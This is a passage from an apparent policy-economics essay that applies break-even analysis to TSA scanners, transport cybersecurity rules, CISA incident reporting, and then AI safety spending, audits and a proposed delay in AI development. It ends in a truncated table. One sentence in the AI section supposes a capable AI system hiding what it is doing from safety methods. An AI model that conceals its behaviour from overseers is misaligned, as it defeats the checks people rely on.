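| Airbus A380 | 557 | 86% | $4.81 billion | 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | 326 | 84% | $2.79 billion | 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | 176 | 84% | $1.43 billion | 7.0 years |
| Airbus A320 | 156 | 85% | $1.31 billion | 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | 138 | 80% | $1.08 billion | 5.3 years |

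TSA summarized the result as one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years. The upper end of that range comes from a plane that hardly fits TSA's scenario, the bombing of domestic passenger aircraft. TSA classed the A380 and the 777 as typically used for international travel. The three smaller planes give a range of 5.3 to 7.0 years.

These figures are break-even risk reductions, so they count only attacks that the scanners avert. If the scanners stopped half of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, such bombers would have to strike once every 2.6 to 11.8 years for the scanners to break even. TSA acknowledged that it had not given a "degree of benefits". It argued instead that terrorists had turned to nonmetallic explosives and that no other technology ready for use could detect both metallic and nonmetallic weapons under clothing.

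### Recalculating the scanner result

The table below shows break-even results for the Boeing 737-800 as one input changes at a time. The scanners break even if, without them, an attack would succeed at least once in the number of years shown. The first column of figures assumes that the scanners stop every attack, so its top entry is TSA's own result.

| Change to TSA's calculation | Scanners stop 100% | Scanners stop 50% | Scanners stop 10% |
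|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Every seat occupied | 8.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Yearly cost from the 2013 proposal, $295.56 million | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| VSL doubled to $18.2 million | 13.6 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion of indirect losses added | 55.9 | 27.9 | 5.6 |

The rule's effectiveness and the indirect losses from an attack affect the break-even result most. If effectiveness falls from 100% to 10%, attacks must be ten times as frequent for the rule to break even. Adding $10 billion for lost output and reduced air travel makes the break-even interval between attacks eight times as long. Doubling the value of a statistical life (VSL), the largest premium for terrorism deaths that the survey evidence might support, has a much smaller effect. The discount rate barely matters, since using 3% instead of 7% gives a yearly cost of $210.47 million and an interval of 6.8 years.

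TSA left out indirect losses because it lacked the data to estimate them, and it warned that its analysis therefore understated the benefits. This warning is fair and applies to every scenario in the rule. But leaving out effectiveness has the opposite effect, because readers may mistake the interval between averted attacks for the interval between attacks. A reader who knows only that both omissions are large can't tell whether the true threshold is above or below the published one.

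About two thirds of the $2.15 billion ten-year cost was incurred from 2008 to 2014, and no decision TSA made in 2016 could recover that money. The Mercatus Center's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* called the earlier version of the analysis an attempt to justify scanners that TSA had already adopted. The relevant cost for deciding whether to keep the scanners is the $235.56 million a year that TSA projected for 2015 to 2017. At that cost, the scanners have to avert one attack on a 737-800 every 6.1 years to break even.

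### How many attacks the scanners would have stopped

As evidence of the threat, TSA listed four plots that used nonmetallic explosives. Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe in 2001, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off one in his underwear in 2009. In 2010 a branch of al-Qaeda hid bombs in two printer cartridges, and in 2012 it built another underwear bomb. Passenger scanners at US airports would not have screened any of these bombs, because Reid and Abdulmutallab boarded abroad, the cartridges traveled as cargo, and the 2012 device never reached a plane.

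One commenter calculated that scanners would have stopped only two bombings in 12 years, at a cost of $3.6 billion, and concluded that they were not worth it. But by TSA's final estimates, 12 years of scanning would cost $2.45 billion, less than the $2.87 billion loss from the destruction of two 737-800s. However, Reid's and Abdulmutallab's bombs failed to bring down their planes, so stopping the two men would not have saved any lives. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the two amount to one expected loss in 12 years. Averting one loss every 12 years would be enough to break even for the A380 and the 777, but not for the three smaller planes.

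Other commenters, including two nonprofits, cited a study that they said found the scanners would have to avert more than one attack every two years to break even. At TSA's cost, that would imply a loss of less than $409 million per attack, which is below the price of an A380 alone, without counting deaths. Unless the study assumed much higher costs, its figure makes more sense as the rate at which attackers would have to strike. If the scanners stopped 10% of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, breaking even would require an attack on an A380 every 2.4 years, or on a 737-700 about every six months.

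Stewart and Mueller's break-even thresholds for air marshals (2.4 attacks a year) and cockpit barriers (one attack every 200 years) count only attacks that would otherwise succeed. The same limit applies to scanners, since some attacks would have failed without them because intelligence agents would have caught the bomber before he reached the airport or his device would not have worked.

TSA replied that critics who counted only the direct cost of a crash had left out fear, lost output and other indirect effects. It also said that the law required it to protect aviation and that it would not wait for "the next attack" to prove the critics wrong. In support, it quoted the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who thought it ridiculous to put "necessarily arbitrary numbers" on the probability of being harmed by a terrorist. That objection applies equally to the critics'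 estimates and to any judgment about whether one averted attack every seven years is likely.

Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) also argued, in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, that TSA had no justification for classifying its risk analysis and that doing so undercut the rulemaking. TSA answered that details of its screening procedures were too sensitive to publish. Another commenter pointed out that academics had published a similar analysis without revealing technical details. TSA could have given a broad range for the share of attacks the scanners stop without disclosing which explosives they miss. Readers could then have used that range to convert the threshold into a rate of attacks.

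### Deterrence and attackers who choose other targets

Scanners can also prevent attacks by discouraging people from trying. TSA quoted Morral and Jackson, who observed in 2009 that a radiation detector at a port could be cost-effective even if it never encountered any weapon material. A deterred attack counts toward the break-even number just as an intercepted one does. But deterrence leaves no record, so a year without attacks may mean that the scanners deterred attackers or that nobody was planning an attack.

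TSA nevertheless argued that the lack of successful attacks supported its view that the scanners worked. A nonprofit organization had noted that there were also no successful attacks from US airports between September 11, 2001, and the arrival of the scanners seven years later. But even if bombers had been succeeding once every 5.25 years on average, there would have been about a 26% chance of seven years without a successful attack. The lack of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the threat before 2008 was too small to justify the scanners, or that the scanners are the reason there have been none since.

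Deterred attackers may also choose other targets. TSA had about 793 scanners at roughly 157 of 460 airports, and one commenter noted that a bomber need only find an airport or a lane without one. TSA replied that it placed the machines where the risk was highest. Another commenter argued that the scanners would just redirect attacks to other places, and TSA responded that it could still protect aviation even though other targets existed. That is a good defense of TSA's legal role, but it does not answer the objection that the break-even calculation overstates the scanners' benefit if attacks move elsewhere.

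If a share s of the attackers whom the scanners stop or deter attack something else and each cause a loss of M, each averted attack saves only L − s × M. For example, if half of those who would have bombed a 737-800 instead attack a train station and cause $1 billion of damage, the saving falls from $1.43 billion to $0.93 billion. To break even, the scanners then have to avert one bombing every 4.6 years instead of every 7.0. If all of them switch and do just as much damage, the saving is zero and the scanners cannot break even, however many bombings they avert.

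LaTourrette and Willis, at the policy research institute RAND, dealt with this problem by measuring the passport rule against the expected loss from all terrorism, $2.7 billion a year in their model. By the same test, ignoring price changes since 2007, the scanners would have to reduce that loss by about 7.6% to cover their cost. If an attack moved from a plane to a train station, the loss would fall only by the difference in damage between the two.

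The 7.6% figure is only as reliable as the model's attack probabilities, but a share of total risk is still easier to judge than a count of averted bombings. Specialists can ask whether bombs that passengers carry onto planes could account for as much as 7.6% of the risk from terrorism.

### Cybersecurity for pipelines and railroads

In May 2021, criminals attacked a major pipeline company with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The company shut down 5,500 miles of East Coast fuel pipeline for about a week. TSA issued emergency cybersecurity orders and later proposed permanent requirements in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), which was open for comment until February 2025. The proposal would require 73 freight railroads, 34 transit agencies and passenger railroads, and 115 pipeline operators to assess their defenses every year, protect critical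 systems and prepare for attacks. Seventy-one bus companies would only have to report incidents.

The proposal would cost $307.8 million a year. TSA divided the cost for each sector by three possible losses from a single incident.

| Sector | Yearly cost | Loss per incident | One incident averted every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight railroads | $98.2 million | $1 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion | 10, 102 or 204 years |
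| Transit and passenger railroads | $125.7 million | $1 billion, $2 billion or $4 billion | 8, 16 or 32 years |
| Pipelines | $83.7 million | $2 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion | 24, 120 or 239 years |

TSA used round numbers for the losses and did not put a separate value on deaths, although it mentioned that hackers might cause trains to derail or collide. For freight, it relied on the railroads' trade association's estimate that a complete national shutdown would cost more than $2 billion a day. The $20 billion scenario therefore equals about ten days without freight trains nationwide, and the $1 billion scenario equals about half a day. For pipelines, TSA assumed that a widespread disruption would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion a day.

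TSA labeled its yearly figures "required risk reduction", which readers could mistake for a percentage of the existing risk. For a $1 billion freight incident the figure is 0.0982, meaning that the rule has to avert 0.0982 incidents a year to break even, not that it has to remove 9.8% of the risk. If such incidents would otherwise happen once every 20 years, the rule would fall short even if it stopped them all, because it would avert only 0.05 a year. The passenger rail figures also contain a misprint, 0.00629 instead of 0.0629, which makes the necessary reduction look a tenth as large as it is.

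TSA concluded that preventing "even a small number" of such incidents could justify the rule's cost, and that the benefits were likely to do so. The second conclusion requires evidence about how often large incidents would happen and what share of them the rule would stop. As evidence of the threat, TSA cited US intelligence assessments that China could almost certainly disrupt pipelines and rail systems, along with breaches at transit agencies in Washington, San Francisco and New York. This evidence shows that capable attackers exist and can get into transit agencies' systems, but not that they cause billion-dollar losses every decade or so.

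TSA's evidence on effectiveness was weaker. It cited a security company's report of a 39 percent change in the number of oil and gas firms with poorly protected networks, and thought the change was probably connected to its 2021 orders. Better-protected networks should make attacks harder, but the report did not measure how many attacks they prevent.

TSA's main calculation used the full cost of the program, including what companies already spend because of the 2021 orders or their own policies. Under lower cost assumptions, the figure for freight railroads fell by a third, to $65.9 million, and the break-even interval for a $1 billion incident lengthened from 10 to 15 years. An analyst who subtracts existing spending from the cost must also exclude the attacks that existing defenses would stop. Otherwise the analysis credits the rule with protection that companies already have.

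TSA priced several alternatives but did not calculate a threshold for each. The cheapest would cost $12 million a year and require companies only to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, identify critical systems, report incidents and prepare a response plan. It would break even if it averted one $1 billion incident every 84 years. The remaining requirements of the full proposal would cost another $296 million a year, so they would have to avert an additional $1 billion incident every 3.4 years to break even. TSA rejected the cheaper version because it would leave an "unacceptable level of risk", but did not estimate how much more risk the full proposal would remove.

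Another alternative would cover only the largest operators, including the six biggest freight railroads, which earn 94% of the industry's revenue. It would cost $204 million a year. Extending the rules to the remaining operators adds $104 million a year, which would break even by preventing one extra $1 billion incident every 9.6 years. TSA argued that an attack on a small railroad could spread to the large ones that depend on it. That may be true, but the argument would have been more persuasive with an estimate of the damage such an attack could do.

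### Reporting cyber incidents

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also part of Homeland Security, proposed a much broader rule in April 2024. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would require organizations in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to 316,244 organizations and cost $244.6 million a year at a 2% discount rate, with a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million around that central estimate. At the top of the range, the risk reduction needed to break even would be 70% higher than at the central estimate.

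A report's main benefit is helping to prevent later attacks, not the one it describes. It helps if CISA spots a weakness that the attackers used and warns other organizations, and they fix it before they are attacked. The rule's effectiveness is the product of the probabilities of these steps. For example, if reports led to timely warnings about a tenth of the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and half of the threatened organizations acted on the warnings in time, the rule would prevent at most 5% of attacks.

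As evidence about the last step, CISA cited a study by Bitsight, a security ratings company, which found that CISA's alerts made organizations almost five times as likely to fix a weakness quickly. The study is more useful than anything TSA published about effectiveness, because it compares what happens with and without an alert. It doesn't show how many additional alerts the new reports would make possible, or how many attacks faster repairs would prevent. Both could be studied, since cyber incidents are common even if catastrophic ones are rare.

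The two cybersecurity proposals also overlap. TSA's proposal would require pipeline and rail operators to report incidents to CISA, and both agencies hope to prevent attacks on the same companies. If better defenses and an early warning together averted a $2 billion attack on a pipeline, each agency could count the full $2 billion toward its own break-even number. The combined benefit would still be $2 billion, so an analyst should also test the two rules together.

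Congress required a final version of the reporting rule within 18 months, or by about October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule was still a proposal when PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* described CISA's plans for town halls on "refining the scope and burden" of the requirements. CISA has said it may reopen the comment period. Narrower coverage would lower the cost, but it would produce fewer reports and so reduce the chance of spotting an attack early.

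### Review by the courts, Congress and the White House

In 2011, a court ordered TSA to take comments on scanners, and those comments persuaded TSA to add the break-even calculation. TSA did not feel that the order obliged it to act quickly, and in July 2015 the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, joined a petition asking the court to compel publication of the rule. Opponents also challenged the final rule, and TSA (2016) filed a brief defending it that December.

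OMB reviewed the scanner rule before publication because of its economic importance, and let TSA publish a threshold without a public estimate of effectiveness, as the 2003 text of Circular A-4 allows. Two weeks after publication, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, issued *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), the report that the law requires on every major rule. GAO's job under that law is to check that an agency has followed the required procedures, not to judge whether scanners will avert an attack every seven years.

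An agency can therefore satisfy its reviewers by choosing a scenario and dividing the loss by the cost. The required frequency of attacks varied across TSA's scenarios by a factor of more than four for scanners and twenty for freight railroads, and TSA did not say how likely any scenario was. It also gave that frequency only in averted attacks, so readers had to guess what share of attacks each rule would stop.

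Comparing a break-even threshold with even rough evidence can be useful. The pipeline requirements break even if they avert one $2 billion incident every 24 years. If attacks of that size would otherwise happen once a decade, the requirements have to prevent 42% of them. At one every 20 years, they have to prevent 84%. If such attacks are rarer than one every 24 years, even preventing all of them would not be enough to break even without other benefits. TSA could have asked security specialists which of these rates was closest to the truth and published their answers next to the threshold.

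## Applying the method to AI safety spending

TSA could compare its break-even thresholds with actual plots and breaches. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale that worries advocates of safety research, so a break-even analysis of safety spending has to start from an assumed loss. The result depends heavily on the size of that loss.

Suppose the US government makes a one-time investment of $10 billion in AI safety research that lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe over the following twenty years. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the program breaks even when it lowers that probability by 1 percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total loss is $3.4 quadrillion and the required reduction is 1 in 340,000. The required reduction is 3,400 times smaller in the second case because the assumed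 loss is 3,400 times larger.

The table extends this arithmetic, which is illustrative and not taken from any study. The last three columns show the share of the baseline risk the program has to remove if that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.1% over the twenty years.

| Loss | Required reduction, in percentage points | Baseline risk 10% | Baseline risk 1% | Baseline risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
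| $1 trillion | 1 | 10% | 100% | Impossible |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A tenth of the US population, $340 trillion | 0.0029 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| The whole US population, $3.4 quadrillion | 0.00029 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

For a $1 trillion loss, someone who puts the baseline risk at 10% can reasonably support the program, but someone who puts it at 0.1% has to reject it, however good the research is. In the bottom row, both should support the program if they expect it to remove 1% of the risk and oppose it if they expect it to achieve nothing. Any dispute between them would then be about whether the research would help prevent the catastrophe, rather than how likely the catastrophe is.

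The baseline risk still matters to anyone who thinks it is extremely small, because the program would not break even by eliminating a 1 in a million chance of extinction. Critics who doubt that the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies to whole populations will also want to use a smaller loss than $3.4 quadrillion, although at $29 per American the program is cheap enough for the VSL to be a fair guide. The table treats the loss as immediate. If the catastrophe came at the end of the twenty years, a discount rate of 3% would multiply every figure in the table by 1.8, and a rate of 7% would multiply it by 3.9.

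A small chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone can dominate the result. Suppose 99 catastrophes in 100 would do $1 trillion of damage and the other would kill the whole US population. The average loss is about $35 trillion, nearly all of it from that one case, and the required reduction falls from 1 percentage point to 0.029. That figure holds only if the research works as well against the worst case as against the others. Methods that stop today's systems from making harmful errors may do little against a much more capable system that hides what it is doing. If the research prevented only the smaller catastrophes, the possibility of extinction would not strengthen the case for the program, and the required reduction would return to about 1 point.

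### What people have estimated

Published estimates of AI risk cover different outcomes, so not all of them match the losses in the table. Clancy's pandemic figures came from a 2022 forecasting tournament that also covered AI. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

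Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate was a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question had no deadline, and it included outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. The VSL can't be used to price those outcomes because it covers only deaths.

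When Grace and colleagues asked other participants about the same outcomes, but only where humans were unable to control advanced AI systems, the median doubled to 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but such a difference caused by wording supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about these numbers. Both sets of estimates also predate the most capable systems now in use.

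For the $10 billion program, these weaknesses matter less than they seem to. Extinction would kill every American, so the bottom row of the table applies, here to a program whose effects last until 2100. To break even, the research has to remove about 1 part in 10,000 of the risk if the domain experts' estimate of 3% is right, or 1 part in 1,300 if the superforecasters' 0.38% is. Few people have views about AI research precise enough for the choice between these estimates to change whether they think the program is worth funding.

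Discounting could reopen the dispute. If extinction came fifty years from now, a 7% discount rate would raise the required share to 0.3% under the experts' estimate and 2.3% under the superforecasters'. On the superforecasters' estimate, a research program would then have to prevent one extinction in 44, rather than one in 1,300 without discounting, and it is harder to judge whether it could.

The risk estimates are much less useful for a $1 trillion accident. None of these questions was about one, and the 12% is for a far larger catastrophe. Even if the risk of a $1 trillion accident is 10%, the research would have to remove at least a tenth of that risk to break even, so supporters would need good estimates of both the risk and the share the research would remove.

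### Smaller incidents and the RAND studies

In a March 2026 study, RAND analyzed a real proposal of about this size, a $10 billion national investment in research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a Dutch-language discussion page, RAND used break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

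Research that makes AI more trustworthy could pay for part of itself without preventing any catastrophe, which would lower the break-even threshold. Suppose ordinary AI failures cost the country $20 billion a year and the hypothetical program affects them for five years. If it prevents 10% of those losses, it saves $10 billion, which covers its whole cost. If it prevents 4%, it saves $4 billion, and the reduction in catastrophic risk only has to justify the other $6 billion. The threshold for a $1 trillion loss then falls from 1 percentage point to 0.6.

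An earlier RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger (2025) covers spending on preparation and response as well as prevention. RAND describes it as a cost-benefit logic for considering what must be true for each approach to justify its costs. Jackson writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that the report's scenarios drew on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. All of the scenarios fell well below a national catastrophe, but he argues that frequent incidents could add up to a very large total.

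Break-even analysis works better for frequent incidents than for extinction. A government can count frequent incidents before and after it adopts a measure, or compare firms that use the measure with firms that don't. Within a few years, it would know roughly whether the measure's benefits exceeded its cost.

Response measures lower the loss instead of the probability. If a backup system for hospitals would cut the damage from an AI-caused outage by 30%, the expected benefit is the probability of the outage multiplied by 30% of the loss, so an analyst can use 30% in place of effectiveness in the ordinary formula. But the benefits of prevention and response can't be added together. If prevention removes 20% of the outages and the backup cuts the damage from the rest by 30%, together they remove 44% of the expected loss, not 50%.

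Jackson thinks prevention has limits. He borrows the idea of the "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents, which act without step-by-step human instructions, into systems of this kind. If Perrow is right, the effectiveness of prevention has a ceiling well below 100%, and some of the money should go to recovery. This is a strong argument for power failures and corrupted databases, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

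Jackson also argues that resilience could be a competitive advantage. A country that develops advanced AI first but suffers many damaging incidents may end up with smaller net benefits than a slower country that manages them well. If so, spending on resilience has a side benefit that an analyst should subtract from its cost. Jackson supports this argument with hypothetical futures in which he assumes large benefits from AI and varies only the risks, so he shows that the advantage is possible but not how large it would be.

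### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

As with the two versions of the industrial safety rule, passing the break-even test doesn't determine how large a program should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much total spending on AI safety makes sense, starting from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per expected death avoided, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of dying. If the danger will arise over the next two decades, that amount can be spread over twenty years, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year, or roughly $1.5 trillion for the United States.

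The 5% of GDP figure assumes that the spending eliminates the whole 1% risk. If it eliminated only a fifth of that risk, spending could reach about 1% of GDP before costs exceeded benefits. Spending 1% of GDP every year for twenty years costs each American about $18,000, so to break even it has to lower everyone's risk of death over that period by 0.18 percentage points. Jones acknowledges that how much spending is justified depends on how effective it is.

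He then built a model in which society chooses how much to spend. In most of the scenarios and input combinations he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified. He reached this result without placing any value on the welfare of future generations.

A simplified version of the choice, with invented inputs, makes the role of effectiveness clear. Let p be the baseline risk that AI kills everyone within twenty years, and let r be the share of it that research could ever remove. Let x be total spending per person and h the amount of spending that halves the removable part. The remaining risk is:

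p × (1 − r + r × 2^(−x/h))

The first dollars remove the most risk, and each further halving costs as much as the one before. Society should keep spending until the next dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one dollar. Valued at the VSL, the best total per person is:

x = h × log₂(0.69 × p × r × VSL / h)

If the expression in parentheses is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, and the best spending is zero. The table assumes that half the risk is removable, with a VSL of $10 million and annual output of $90,000 per person. It leaves out discounting.

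| Cost per person of halving the removable risk | Best yearly spending if the baseline risk is 1% | Best yearly spending if the baseline risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.17% of GDP | 0.23% of GDP |
| $5,000 | 0.78% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 0.88% | 3.5% |
| $50,000 | Zero | 5.0% |

When research is very effective, the best budget is small, because a little money removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. A fivefold increase in the baseline risk raises that budget by only about a third. When research is ineffective, the best budget depends heavily on the baseline risk. In the last row, someone who believes the risk is 5% should want to spend a twentieth of national output on safety, while someone who believes it is 1% should want to spend nothing.

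The result is zero because the reduction in risk is worth less than it costs. People would pay $50,000 each to eliminate the removable part of a 1% risk, but spending $50,000 per person removes only half of that part, which is worth $25,000. Smaller budgets also fail to break even. The $10 billion program costs $29 per person, and at $50,000 for each halving it would lower the risk by about 1 in 490,000, less than the 1 in 340,000 needed to break even. At $5,000 for each halving, the same program would lower the risk by 1 in 49,000 and return about seven times its cost.

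The best level of spending can also be zero because the baseline risk is tiny or because spending can remove almost none of it. But a larger program isn't always ruled out if the first dollars achieve little. Research sometimes needs expensive equipment or a critical number of specialists before it produces anything useful, so $10 billion might fail where $50 billion would succeed. An analyst who assumes that the first dollar is always the most effective will miss this.

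Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces Jones's reasoning with car airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. At $500, an airbag breaks even if it lowers the risk of death over the life of the car by 1 in 20,000. The article concludes that society should spend much more on AI safety than it does now. The airbag comparison explains well how to value a reduction in risk, but engineers can measure what airbags do because cars crash every day, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

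The article also discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford University and working at Anthropic, an AI company that does safety research. He wrote the paper before he went there. Readers can check his reasoning by changing the inputs, most importantly how much risk each dollar removes.

### Whether the case depends on future people

The case for spending more to prevent extinction doesn't have to count future generations, though philosophers who favor such spending often appeal to the enormous number of people who would otherwise live in the future. If the United States spent $340 billion over ten years on reducing the combined danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, the benefit to Americans alive today would be enough to break even if the spending lowered the chance of everyone's death in that decade by 1 in 10,000. For a catastrophe that would kill half the population,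 the required reduction is 1 in 5,000.

Someone who gives no weight to unborn people can therefore support a great deal of spending. Future people matter more in deciding where to stop. In the simplified model, a 1% baseline risk and a halving cost of $5,000 give a best total of about $14,000 per person. If future lives made extinction ten times as bad, the best total would be about $31,000, or 1.7% of GDP a year. The budget only roughly doubles because each further reduction of the same size costs more. At a halving cost of $50,000, the higher valuation would matter far more, raising the best budget from zero to about 8% of GDP.

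### Evidence on effectiveness

As with CISA's reporting rule, an analyst can divide the effect of safety spending into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose the $10 billion program has a 10% chance of producing an important safety method that companies would not have found anyway. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the developers of the most dangerous systems adopt the method, and if they adopt it, it prevents 20% of catastrophes. The program's effectiveness is the product of these three percentages, or 1%.

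With a baseline risk of 1%, the program lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. This is 34 times the reduction it needs to break even if the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, but only a hundredth of what it needs if the loss is $1 trillion. Even if the three steps were off by a factor of ten, the program would still break even in the first case and fall short in the second, so even a crude estimate is useful.

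The first step depends partly on how much safety research companies would do without the public money. If $10 billion of public research led companies to cut their own safety research by $6 billion, the government would have bought only $4 billion of extra work. To break even, each dollar of extra work would then have to reduce risk by two and a half times as much as if companies had cut nothing.

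Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The survey covered users of AI, not developers of the most advanced systems, but the result suggests that companies adopt AI faster than they adopt controls on it. If so, getting companies to use existing safety methods might reduce risk more per dollar than developing new ones.

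Laws could force adoption, but specialists are doubtful about them. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US experts in three rounds in January and February 2025, asking them to rate 11 categories of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. The experts were not optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most categories, and they became more skeptical from one round to the next. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term and that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures.

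These ratings don't measure effectiveness, since a policy can be hard to pass and still work well. The panel was small, and its members answered before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some of their views. Still, if no law is likely to require developers to use the results of publicly funded research, an analyst who assumes they will use them should explain why.

The federal center that tests advanced AI systems, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is allocated $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. If the loss is the whole US population, the American center breaks even by lowering the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 340 million. If the loss is $1 trillion, it has to lower the yearly risk of that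 loss by 1 in 100,000.

Both thresholds are low, but tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. The Associated Press reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A developer can still fix a fault that the center reports to it privately. But other developers can't learn from an unpublished result, and customers can't use it to avoid the faulty system. More money alone would not restore those benefits.

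The center's budget is about 1/30,000 of what 1% of GDP would provide. That comparison leaves out spending by companies, universities and charities, and it doesn't show that the center could use 30,000 times as much. Trained researchers are scarce, and a budget that grew much faster than their number might mostly raise salaries. The gap does suggest that the United States is still spending its first public dollars on this work, and in Jones's kind of reasoning the first dollars are usually the most valuable.

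Some safety spending might increase the risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them more useful, and companies may then build more powerful ones sooner. A test that misses a dangerous ability can give false reassurance. Suppose the $10 billion program has a 20% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 5% chance of increasing it by 20%. The expected reduction and increase are both 1% of the baseline risk, so they cancel out.

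In that case, no loss is large enough to justify the program. If the chance of harm were slightly above 5%, a larger loss would make the program look worse, because the size of the loss multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. Advocates who rely on a loss in the quadrillions therefore need good reasons to think that the research reduces the risk more than it increases it. One reason could be that the program favors projects unlikely to speed up AI development, such as tests that reveal dangerous behavior or better security against theft.

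Governments can fund a pilot before committing all the money. Suppose a catastrophe would kill ten million people, a loss of $100 trillion, and has a baseline risk of 1%. The $10 billion program has a 10% chance of removing 5% of that risk and otherwise achieves nothing. If it works, its benefit is $50 billion, so its expected benefit is $5 billion and it fails the break-even test. But if a $500 million pilot could show whether the approach works, the government would fund the full program only if it does. The expected gain would be 10% of the $40 billion net benefit, or $4 billion, which is eight times the cost of the pilot.

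## Applying the method to AI regulation and delay

Regulation can cost society very little or a great deal, depending on whether it delays AI itself. An audit requirement mainly costs auditors' fees and staff time. A rule that delays more capable AI by a year also deprives society of whatever that AI would have produced, including any medical advances, so it must reduce risk by much more to break even.

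### An audit mandate

Suppose a law requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire outside auditors, at an assumed total cost of $100 million a year. To break even, the audits have to prevent one $1 billion event every ten years, or one $2 trillion event every 20,000 years. If the audits prevent only a tenth of such events, they break even if the smaller kind would otherwise happen once a year, or the larger kind once every 2,000 years.

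The $1 billion figure matches a threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Valued at $13 million each, 50 deaths come to $650 million, so the audits would have to prevent one 50-death incident every six and a half years.

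Audits could help against both kinds of event. If they averted one $1 billion event every 20 years, that would cover half their cost, and they would only have to lower the yearly probability of the $2 trillion event by 1 in 40,000 to cover the rest. The smaller events are easier to study. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy research group, cites recent cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that developers already have trouble controlling their models. Investigators could estimate what such incidents cost and how many an audit would have caught.

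IFP wants Congress to give the federal center that tests advanced AI systems at least $84 million a year, up from $10 million now. The extra $74 million a year would break even if it averted one more $1 billion event every 13.5 years. The increase is close enough to the assumed $100 million to be a useful comparison, but it would pay for government staff and tests, so it is not an estimate of what private audits cost.

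Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, so a state legislature can pass an AI law without following it. A federal agency that wrote an audit rule could copy TSA's break-even tables for pipelines and railroads. It should also estimate the share of dangerous faults that the auditors would find and the companies would fix, which TSA's tables left out.

### A one-year delay

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP considers the term vague, and the proposals differ in how much they would slow AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

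- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a nine-month lag before companies can use a new model for AI research
- a cap on the existential risk each company may impose, such as 1% a month

Suppose a regulation delays more capable AI by a year and costs the United States $500 billion of output. At $13 million per death, the extinction of the US population is a loss of $4.4 quadrillion, so to break even the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 8,800. If earlier AI would also have averted 300,000 deaths, the delay costs another $3.9 trillion and the required reduction rises to about 0.1 percentage points.

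| Cost of a one-year delay | Required reduction, in percentage points | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion of output | 0.011 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
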